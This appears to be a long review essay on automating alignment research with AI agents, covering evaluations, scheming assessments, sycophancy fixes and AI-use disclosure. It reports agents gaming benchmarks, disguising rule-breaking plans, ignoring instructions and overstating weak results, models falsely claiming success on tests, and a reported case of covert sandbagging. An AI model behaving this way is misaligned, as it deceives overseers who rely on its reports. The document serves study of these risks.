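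*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025), an outside evaluation of the first version, found that five of the 12 experiments the system proposed failed because of coding errors, and the ones that ran often gave flawed or misleading results. Several manuscripts contained invented numbers. The system also relied on simple keyword searches to judge whether its ideas were new. These findings concern a system from 2024, and agents have become much better at coding since then.

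Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, explain why acceptance at a conference is weak evidence. Generating papers is cheap, so a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. Reviewing is also noisy. In both 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and rerunning the process would have reversed about half of the acceptances.

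### Testing agents on unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues propose a different test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They take the main research question from a good paper that is not yet public, give it to an agent, and ask the paper's authors to review what the agent produces. The agent can't find the answer online, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

Researchers tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about personas and one about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. For each paper's question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs and web access to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The authors gave the results 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, both clear rejections. Originality scored highest, at 3 and 2 out of 4.

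The agents did all the engineering without help, and their early ideas closely resembled those of the human authors. But they then tested these ideas on small datasets that they had put together by hand or generated artificially, got negative results, and presented them as substantial findings. Tests that small often miss real effects, so their negative results mean little.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later pointed out. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent, so lack of time or money doesn't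 explain the result. They also ignored explicit instructions, including the page limit.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that the original scaffold caused them.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But their specific complaints, such as conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, are hard to attribute to bias alone. Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents fail, and the researchers plan to test more papers with newer models.

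### Why the results differ

Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the successful AARs in August and the agents whose papers the authors rejected. The model therefore can't be the main reason for the different outcomes. The studies set very different kinds of task:

| Study | Who set the question | What decided success | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | The person or model that wrote the idea | Reviewers of the finished paper | One per idea |
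| Wen and colleagues | Researchers | One test score | Unlimited during 800 agent-hours |
| Chen and colleagues | Researchers | Three to five benchmarks | About 150 per failure |
| *The AI Scientist-v2* | The system | Workshop reviewers | Three submitted papers |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Authors of unpublished papers | The same authors | One six-day run per question |

With a measurable target, an agent can tell when to give up on an idea. AARs working on jailbreaks switched to a different kind of training when the leaderboard showed that it worked better. The agents in the shadow evaluations received criticism instead of a score. An agent can respond to criticism by rewording a paper, which is easier than starting again, and nothing in the process showed these agents that rewording had not improved the research.

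When each trial is short, testing many ideas can make up for most of them being bad. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), a system tried to improve on existing papers, and only about one idea in ten worked. If that rate is typical, finding a success takes about five hours of GPU time when each trial lasts 30 minutes, and about 1,000 hours of expert work when each takes as long as a Stanford project. Anthropic suggests that the number of ideas could compensate for weak research judgement. That is plausible for work like the AARs', but it can't be true of projects that take months, because a team can try only a few and has to choose them well.

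The AARs also started after people had done much of the conceptual work. Before using a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers to check that it measured the intended behaviour. They paired each failure with a model that still had room to improve, and they decided which side effects would rule a method out. In the shadow evaluations, people supplied the question, but the agents had to decide what evidence would answer it, and they failed at this. The Stanford participants were competent people testing a method that someone else had specified, and the AI ideas still lost their lead. Good execution therefore doesn't make up for a weak idea unless the person doing the work is free to change it.

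## Which alignment questions suit the tools

The agents have succeeded on problems with a measurable target, which suggests giving the tools any question whose answers can be scored. Researchers disagree about how much of alignment this covers and how far a good score justifies trusting an answer.

### The case for wide use

Chen and colleagues argue for starting with well-known failures such as sycophancy and deception, because public benchmarks can show whether a fix has worked. Progress on these failures currently has to wait for people to propose a method, run the experiment, and check that the fix holds outside the original test without damaging the model's other abilities.

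*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a LessWrong post from November 2026, proposes one large benchmark of safety research tasks. Existing benchmarks each cover only a small part of the field. The proposed tasks would have numeric results that anyone can check, so researchers could give them even to AI systems they don't trust. Examples include making a small model more resistant to jailbreaks, and auditing games, in which a team looks for a fault planted in a model. Handing over such tasks would leave people more time to work out how AI systems might cause harm, design new measurements and interpret surprising results. The benchmark would also show which models are good at which tasks and give AI companies a reason to compete on safety research.

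Another proposed use is to detect sandbagging. frmsaul cites an OpenAI report that its GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research tasks. But a low score on the benchmark could also mean that a model is bad at the work. To tell the difference, testers would have to compare the model's score with its results on equally hard tasks unrelated to safety.

In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, lists areas where researchers can now measure progress, including weak-to-strong supervision, audits of models before release, and AI control. In other areas, he suggests, people could write scoring instructions, let agents optimise against them, and tighten the instructions until they are hard to game. He also says decisions requiring research taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time.

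An hour spent choosing a project can commit two people to it for four months, so the time those decisions take is a poor measure of how much they matter. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) identifies the bottleneck as turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which directions deserve work. On that view, good judgement becomes more valuable as experiments become easier to carry out, and the field should stop funding extra capacity to run them.

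### How a convincing assessment can be wrong

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which a developer uses its current AI agents, together with human researchers, to study a more capable successor and estimate the probability that it is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the next one. The paper argues from four premises that such an assessment could convince everyone and still be disastrously wrong.

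Alignment research measures proxies because the direct test would be too dangerous. Someone therefore has to judge what the proxies show, such as how much we can learn about a model trained to behave well from one deliberately trained to misbehave.

**People cannot reliably check some of these judgements.** Judgements are difficult to check when human opinion is wrong in a consistent direction, because asking more people doesn't help. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Many other judgements without a clear rule are easy to check, such as whether a photo contains a bus.

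Errors are correlated across papers because copies of one model have the same weights and training data, human reviewers have similar biases, and papers borrow each other's methods and assumptions. Ten papers that all suggest a system is safe may therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would.

Suppose a team begins with a 20% chance that a model is scheming, or odds of 1 to 4. Agents then write ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, they cut the odds by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and the risk falls to about 1 in 4,000. But suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, that the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that, if it is wrong, a scheming model would produce equally reassuring results. With $q = 0.1$, the odds after $n$ papers are

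$$O_n = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(1-q)\,2^{-n} + q\right]$$

In this made-up example, the risk after ten papers is about 1 in 40, a hundred times higher than in the first calculation. More papers based on the same theory can never bring it below 1 in 41, but one equally strong paper that doesn't depend on the theory would halve it. For the same reason, a large volume of machine research may add little.

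**Developers may not get a second try at deciding whether to release a system.** Later experiments corrected the mistake about the aether, but a dangerous system may already be in use by the time anyone finds the flaw in its safety assessment. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes this as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback, because the most direct way to learn what a system does is to release it fully.

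The argument doesn't require any agent to be deceptive. Training models partly on human approval discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice and can reward the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are weakest. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. The amount of machine research may also push reviewers to read quickly.

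Some evidence suggests that current models produce misleading work without any long-term plan. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The claim that machine errors will be harder to spot than human ones is a prediction, and the paper proposes experiments to test it.

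Two remedies might work, but the paper finds a problem with each. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and so become better at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent's new ones won't either. Developers could also break a hard judgement into smaller ones, as Ought hoped to do with Elicit. Some of the smaller judgements will still be hard, and combining them requires knowing which could be wrong for the same reason.

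### Replies to the argument

Several replies argue that the work can be checked. Chen and colleagues, responding directly to the paper, say that in their experiments a benchmark decides whether a fix works, rather than a fallible person. This is a good answer for failures that people already know how to measure, but people still had to choose the benchmarks, and methods developed on one benchmark often failed on others. Chen and colleagues also call their evaluations proxies and say that the results may not extend to open-ended research.

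Leike replies in *Alignment is not solved* that people will be able to understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, because alignment research is their own field. He adds that if the researcher's taste is poor, people can filter its findings and have models replicate the most interesting ones several times. Replication guards well against lucky results but much less against shared mistakes, since a model that repeats its own experiment will probably repeat its assumptions too. Leike also acknowledges that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite spending much of the year on them.

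Another reply is that safety doesn't have to be right first time. Leike expects automated researchers to arrive through small improvements to existing models, so developers can adapt their safeguards as they go. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* makes the same point about successive model releases. Small steps help if developers can catch a mistake while it is still minor. Today they often can, because the written reasoning of misbehaving models tends to reveal their intentions. But the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise already uses small steps. If a model's faults stay hidden until it has an opportunity to do harm, several small releases could go well before one goes badly.

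Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, accepts that some alignment work is hard to evaluate, but doesn't think it has to stay that way. Companies that want AI to do biology or devise business strategies will face similar problems, so he expects a lot of effort to go into solving them. He also proposes using automated researchers on questions that experiments can settle, including which ways of checking AI work are reliable, and then applying those methods to harder questions. He accepts that a mistake in a safety argument might not allow another attempt, whereas a mistake in research on making models more capable usually results in a failed training run.

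People might also discount machine-made research. A team that knows some of its agents' work is bad, but not which parts, could give all of it less weight. Undetected errors would then be more likely to waste effort than to cause overconfidence. It is reasonable to expect this discounting from researchers who have seen agents fail, but less so from a manager who has a release date and wants the evidence to be good.

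None of these replies does much to address the premise about shared errors. Using models from different companies would probably help, though these models learn from much of the same text.

### Two ways to sort the questions

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of work | How people judge it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Whether a score improves | Lowering a model's rate of sycophancy |
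| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out when a model pretends to share its trainers' aims |
| Conceptual research | Mostly by thinking about it | Deciding what would count as deception |

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science, because experiments and proofs can contradict them. Their record is much weaker in philosophy and in predicting the future, which he gives as typical conceptual fields.

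Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, sorts this work by purpose. Empirical research means designing and running experiments towards a given aim. Conceptual research means working out what the aim should be, how to reach it and how to measure it. Direct alignment work means making a particular system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data or supervising it during training. He compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

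For someone choosing what to delegate, the most useful part of this division is that it counts benchmark design as conceptual work. Handing an agent both the test design and the experiments is an easy mistake to make, since the same person often does both. A flaw in the test affects every later experiment aimed at raising the score, and Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to grow once agents write their own metrics.

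Cotton-Barratt sees little need to speed up the automation of empirical alignment research, because it requires nearly the same abilities as capabilities research, which companies are automating anyway. He would rather people worked out what the agents should measure. frmsaul thinks safety research needs its own benchmark to keep pace. They disagree about how far skill at one kind of research carries over to the other. Testing several models on both kinds would provide some evidence, and the proposed benchmark could be used for the safety tests.

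Neither way of sorting shows how carefully to check an answer. For that, it helps to ask how much of our usual trust comes from the work itself and how much from knowing who did it. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented it. A reader trusts a colleague's literature review partly because the colleague would have mentioned skipping half the papers. A fluent review from a model offers less of this second kind of evidence, so the reader has to check more of the text.

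### A method to reduce sycophancy

The tools can do nearly all the work of searching for a training method that makes a model less sycophantic, because this is empirical research with a score from the start. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents had to improve three scores at once. Two tests measure whether a model changes its answers, or its feedback on a piece of writing, to suit the user's opinion. The third uses stories from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Chen and colleagues then tested the best method on a benchmark the agents had not seen, in which users build on false claims and keep pushing back over several turns. They also used 700 other questions to check whether the model had lost abilities.

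People should still choose those tests. They might add conversations where the user is right, since otherwise a method could score well by making the model stubborn.

Anyone who can train a small model can check the result by retraining it, trying a new test and reading some of its conversations. They also need to check how the agent got its score. A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had rerun an existing method hoping for a luckier result. In ten, it had written training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. Some cases fell into more than one category. Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the cheating, so the monitor may have missed tricks that the model doesn't classify as cheating.

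If an error got through, the team would probably lose a few weeks, or some users would get a model that still flatters them. Users can notice and complain, and the developer can retrain the model. Applying the method to a product makes it direct alignment work and raises the stakes, because any side effect the tests missed is then in the model people use.

### A survey of arguments about deceptive models

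Suppose a researcher wants to survey the arguments for and against the claim that training will produce models that deceive their developers. This is conceptual work, but much of it is searching. A deep-research tool can find the forum posts and papers, list the arguments, link each to its replies, and suggest objections that nobody seems to have answered.

Anyone can check that a source cited in a survey exists and contains the quoted sentence. The person who made an argument can say whether the survey states it fairly, and in a field this small that person will often answer an email. A specialist can notice a missing debate. It is much harder to check whether an argument is sound, because experts disagree. Africa wrote in March 2026 that AI can help people think of precise versions of a vague concern but cannot tell whether a version captures the right concern, and that this was unlikely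 to change within 18 months. Models are only modestly accurate at predicting which proposals safety researchers prefer, which is consistent with Africa's view, though it is a different test.

A survey can also draw an unsupported conclusion from accurate citations when papers define a term differently. Bowkis and colleagues count a model as scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues any hidden objective. They point out that other common definitions, including one Carlsmith used in 2023, cover only models that behave well in training to gain power later. A survey might cite an argument that training rarely produces schemers in the narrow sense, then present it as a reply to a paper that uses the broad one. The argument would not show that scheming in the broad sense is rare. The researcher can guard against this by asking the tool to record each author's definition next to the argument,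 and by reading the passages where those definitions differ.

An unnoticed error here might send a project in the wrong direction for several months, or lead a team to think a worry has been answered when it hasn't. Teams can usually recover, because the original arguments remain available. The problem is harder when many teams use the same tool and it leaves out the same argument every time. Surveys by different people have different gaps, so a reader who compares two of them has some chance of noticing an omission.

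### A claim that a model is safe to release

A claim that a model is safe to release draws on all of Cotton-Barratt's types. The tools can help produce some of the evidence, including scores and experiments, but no score can measure whether the evidence as a whole is enough, so the final judgement is conceptual. Chen and colleagues also note that some failures have no benchmark yet, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one.

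The tools can still help by looking for reasons the claim might be false. An ideation system can propose untested ways the model could cause harm and experiments to look for them. The tool's weak judgement matters less for this task than for arguing that the model is safe, because a bad suggestion wastes some time and a good one might stop a bad release. A tool can also draft a list of the assumptions behind each piece of evidence. Safety engineers already use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to record which pieces depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest that such methods might help here.

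It would be unwise to let the tool estimate the overall risk or pick the few papers that the decision-makers read. If it picks the papers, the decision depends on its judgement of which evidence matters, even though the selection looks like a time-saving clerical job.

Specialists can check individual experiments, and people outside the company can repeat some of them, but nobody can reliably check the overall judgement before release. An unnoticed error could cause serious harm that no later version would undo. Shared assumptions can greatly inflate confidence, so a team should focus its human effort on evidence that doesn't share a model, methods or theory with the rest.

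A team can at least measure how well its reviewers find errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one group has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another group, with AI help, tries to find them. If the reviewers found 12 of 20 planted errors, they would probably miss about 40% of similar errors in real work. The estimate would be of little use for kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

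## How much safety teams use them

Safety researchers use language models to search the literature, and some use them to find or criticise ideas. The most direct evidence is the AI-use statements that authors now attach to their papers, which show what kinds of use occur but not how common each is.

### Reading one AI-use statement

In the TASTE project, models did several jobs. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and filtered the research proposals, and that they evaluated other models as judges. The team generated ideas on a large scale, but for people to rate rather than to pick its own next project.

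Models also sorted the raters' recorded disagreements by cause and checked whether other models' explanations relied on the question that had prompted a proposal. They helped with the routine work of writing code, producing figures, searching the literature, formatting references, and drafting and editing text.

Baig and colleagues claim the study design, the human data collection and the final text as their own. They must mean that they reviewed the text and answer for it, not that they wrote every sentence, since models helped draft it. The same reading applies to the other two claims, so the study design could be theirs even if they had discussed it at length with a model first. Nothing suggests that they did, but the statement doesn't rule it out. "Assist with literature search" is just as vague, since it could describe one query or most of the reading.

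### Six more statements

Six other papers on AI safety and governance, all from autumn 2026, describe quite different habits.

- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) had funding from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. Its authors used AI to search the literature and discuss the findings, and to get feedback on research ideas and experimental design.
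- *APEX-Harm* (2026) tests the safety of AI agents in shared workspaces. Its authors used AI to discover topics or gaps, brainstorm concepts and search for information.
- *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) credits the idea and framework solely to the authors. ChatGPT and Claude searched the literature, checked and extended the formal model, and derived several of the mathematical results.
- *SCOUT* (2026) presents a way to check the safety of agents that operate computers. Its authors used AI to find related work, checked the suggestions by hand, and report no use for hypotheses.
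- *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) rules out any use for ideas, hypotheses, experiment design or literature review. AI did help with coding, analysis and drafting.
- *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) came partly out of the MATS fellowship. Its authors used models for code and for checking algebra, and mention neither literature nor ideas.

Five of the seven teams, counting TASTE, used AI to search for literature or information. Two used it to help form or test ideas, and none reports that a model proposed the paper's main hypothesis. Seven papers are too few to estimate a rate, and they were not chosen at random.

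*Alignment by Socialization* also shows how hard it is to separate AI ideas from human ones. Its authors supplied the framework, but models extended it and worked out some of its consequences, so a count of "AI ideas" could reasonably include or exclude the paper.

### Why a statement can leave ideas out

Conference rules influence what authors report. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose AI use for proposing or refining hypotheses, but only recommends disclosure for finding and summarising literature, identifying gaps and brainstorming. A researcher who asks a chatbot which questions about sycophancy people have neglected, picks one, and writes the hypothesis alone could therefore leave the chatbot out of the disclosure statement. Likewise, a paper that mentions no AI literature search may still have relied on one.

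The standard wording is also ambiguous. *SCOUT* lists eight kinds of AI use that its authors avoided, then adds that some of them are "not applicable to this work". A reader can't tell whether the authors developed their hypotheses without AI or had no formal hypotheses.

ICLR's suggested wording is nearly identical to a template in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026). They designed it after asking 109 computer scientists which uses of AI authors need to disclose. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), proposing hypotheses averaged 3.54 and identifying relevant literature 2.46. The respondents were volunteers, so they may care about disclosure more than most. Still, their answers suggest that authors who don't disclose using AI for a literature search may simply think it isn't worth mentioning, not be trying to hide it.

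Mohapatra and Pruthi also had a model extract and classify 13,867 AI-use statements, 12,577 of them from papers submitted to ICLR 2026. More than a third of the ICLR submissions had no statement. Of those that did, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper, and almost half listed tasks that the authors had not used AI for.

An identical statement denying that a language model took any part in ideation or research design appeared in 95 ICLR submissions. Overlapping authorship did not explain the repetition, and a detector flagged the text as machine-written. These copies make up less than 1% of the ICLR statements, so they barely affect the totals. But they show how easily authors can deny using AI for ideas, and reviewers have almost no way to check such a denial.

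### Researchers in other fields

Surveys avoid some of these problems because respondents have no paper to defend. In *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape*, a 2026 survey of software engineering researchers, idea generation accounted for 21% of the reported uses of generative AI and data analysis for 24%. The idea category included answers such as generating summaries of published papers, so the 21% is not a figure for ideas alone. The researchers used AI more cautiously once they reached research design.

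*How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) is a think-aloud study, in which participants describe what they are doing as they work. They found AI most useful for discovering papers, especially in fields they didn't know. They made only partial use of it for ideas, with some resistance, and none relied on it for a project from start to finish.

In both studies, as in the seven statements, literature search is more common than help with ideas. Safety researchers may still behave differently, because they know the models well, which could make them either keener or more suspicious, and because much of their literature is on forums that academic search tools cover badly. The best-documented case in the field is the Shallow Review, whose team used models to help filter and sort links. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by about 20% a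 year, and expects the list to become unmanageable by hand even with that help. Such growth probably leads more teams to use models for reading than for choosing projects.

### What company figures measure

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August. The same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* described an automated research intern that does well-defined tasks under human direction, while "people still set our research priorities".

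Neither statement measures how many AI-generated ideas a team adopted. A group could choose all its own projects and hand most of the experiments to an agent, which would then lead much of the work without having suggested any of the projects. A researcher could also get an idea from a ten-minute chat with a model, and two people could spend four months on it by hand. The model would then have led almost none of the work, even though the project was based on its idea.

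Safety teams' use is also hard to infer from company-wide figures because the teams are small. Arb Research put safety staff at less than 5% of the workforce at each of five large AI companies. If a safety team did 5% of a company's research and development, a company-wide figure of 26% could mean either that Claude led none of the team's work and 27% of everyone else's, or that it led all of the team's work and 22% of everyone else's.

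OpenAI's statement about priorities is also compatible with the use of AI-generated ideas. A person can set a priority after reading a model's suggestions, and priorities don't determine every project. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". If he is right, many projects begin with individual researchers, and a statement from the company's leaders can't cover how each of them found an idea.

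Arb Research also lists a group for automated alignment research among Google DeepMind's safety teams. This shows that the company is investing in such tools, but it doesn't show whether its other safety researchers take ideas from them. Anthropic's AARs are a clearer case of a lab testing machine-proposed methods, but the proposals were themselves the subject of the study.

The human proposals behind TASTE came from full-time researchers, who pitched them to fellows in Anthropic's fellowship programme. That doesn't show whether a model had helped develop the ideas. The selectors might not have noticed such help, since two machine-written proposals went through a selection round for the same programme in a blind trial.

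### Papers in bulk, and the forums' rules

Outside the labs, one LessWrong user built an automated research assistant that reads a few papers and writes new ones on related topics. The user gave it one paper on auctioning sponsored questions in chatbots and another on alignment and incomplete contracts, and it returned four complete papers about half an hour later.

One of them asks when a chatbot will steer a user towards a question that earns the company more money. Let $\Delta V$ be the value the user loses by being steered, $\Delta B$ the extra revenue, and $w$ the weight that the system gives to revenue. The paper's main result is that steering happens when

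$$0 < \Delta V < w\,\Delta B$$

This result follows in one line if the system maximises the user's value plus $w$ times revenue, because it then steers whenever the weighted revenue exceeds the user's loss. The model might still be useful for working out, say, how large a fine would stop the steering. The user left readers to judge whether the result was true or useful, and they would have to read the paper to do so.

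The user then gave the system well-known alignment papers. It drew on two papers about training models to be harmless to propose treating each type of harm as a separate constraint with its own penalty. It drew on work about debate between AI systems to propose using disagreement between the debaters as a signal to call in an expert auditor.

The user calls the papers flawed, with assumptions that don't hold, ideas that don't carry over and conclusions that don't follow. They argue that the papers still have positive expected value, because otherwise the work might not have been done. This leaves out the time needed to read them. If one paper in 50 contained a useful idea and each took an hour to assess, a specialist would spend 50 hours finding that idea. The user recognises filtering as the next problem, and suggests that voters pick the best papers, annotators revise them and a committee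 approves the result. People or models could fill any of these roles, though the user thinks a human is probably still needed. Models did little better than chance at matching researchers' preferences on TASTE, so an all-model panel would be a poor filter. The user reports no project that took up one of the ideas.

Since March 2026, LessWrong has required authors to put machine-written text in a block labelled with the model that wrote it. The rule also covers human text that a model has substantially edited, and machine text that a person has edited afterwards. Software rejects a post if the text outside these blocks scores too high on a machine-text detector, and this check now applies to established users as well as new ones. The moderators argue that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes, and that an author can't vouch in the same way for sentences someone else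 wrote.

The rules exempt text that a person wrote using facts, arguments or examples that a model helped to find or develop. A researcher can therefore take a research idea from a chatbot, explain it in their own words and post it without a label. This fits the moderators' aim, because the author still vouches for the argument, but it means that counting the labelled blocks would not show where ideas come from. LessWrong's earlier policy let authors attach a transcript of an AI research conversation in a collapsible section. Such transcripts would be better evidence, but authors did not have to post them.

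The EA Forum (2026), which serves the effective altruism community, tried asking authors to disclose their AI use. Some disclosed too much, including people who had used AI only for research. Others posted low-effort machine text and claimed to have edited it substantially. In July, the moderators began testing automatic labels based on a detector's score instead. These labels can help readers avoid machine prose, but the detector scores only the wording, so it can't identify where an idea came from. The change also gives authors less reason to mention using AI for research.

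### A record that would answer the question

None of these sources measures the share of safety projects that began with a machine's idea. A team could measure it by keeping a short record for every proposal it seriously considers, including the ones it rejects. For a hypothetical project on sycophancy, the record might look like this:

- **Idea:** test whether a fix for sycophancy survives further training on other tasks.
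- **Source:** a researcher asked a deep-research tool for untested assumptions in the literature, and this was the fourth of six it listed.
- **Changes:** a colleague added a second model and dropped one benchmark.
- **Selected by:** two team members, from 12 proposals, without knowing that five came from models.
- **Outcome:** finished, abandoned or changed direction after four months, and whether anyone had used the result a year later.

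The team should record the source of each idea before the experiments start, since people may remember a successful idea as their own and a failed one as the model's. The source field needs more than two options, because a single "AI-assisted" box would not distinguish a model that proposes a question from one that criticises a person's question. Literature searches need their own entry, recording which tool the researcher used and whether it found anything that changed the plan.

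A single team would learn little from one year of records. If three of its 20 projects came from models' ideas, the best estimate would be 15%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be from 3% to 38%. If ten teams combined their records and found 30 such projects among 200, the range would narrow to about 10% to 21%. Laboratories could publish these totals without revealing any individual project.

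Comparing the outcomes of machine and human ideas would take more care, because a team that distrusts machine ideas might accept only the exceptional ones, which would succeed more often than its human ideas. To reduce this bias, selectors could judge proposals without knowing the source, as in the example, and the team could carry out a few rejected proposals chosen at random.
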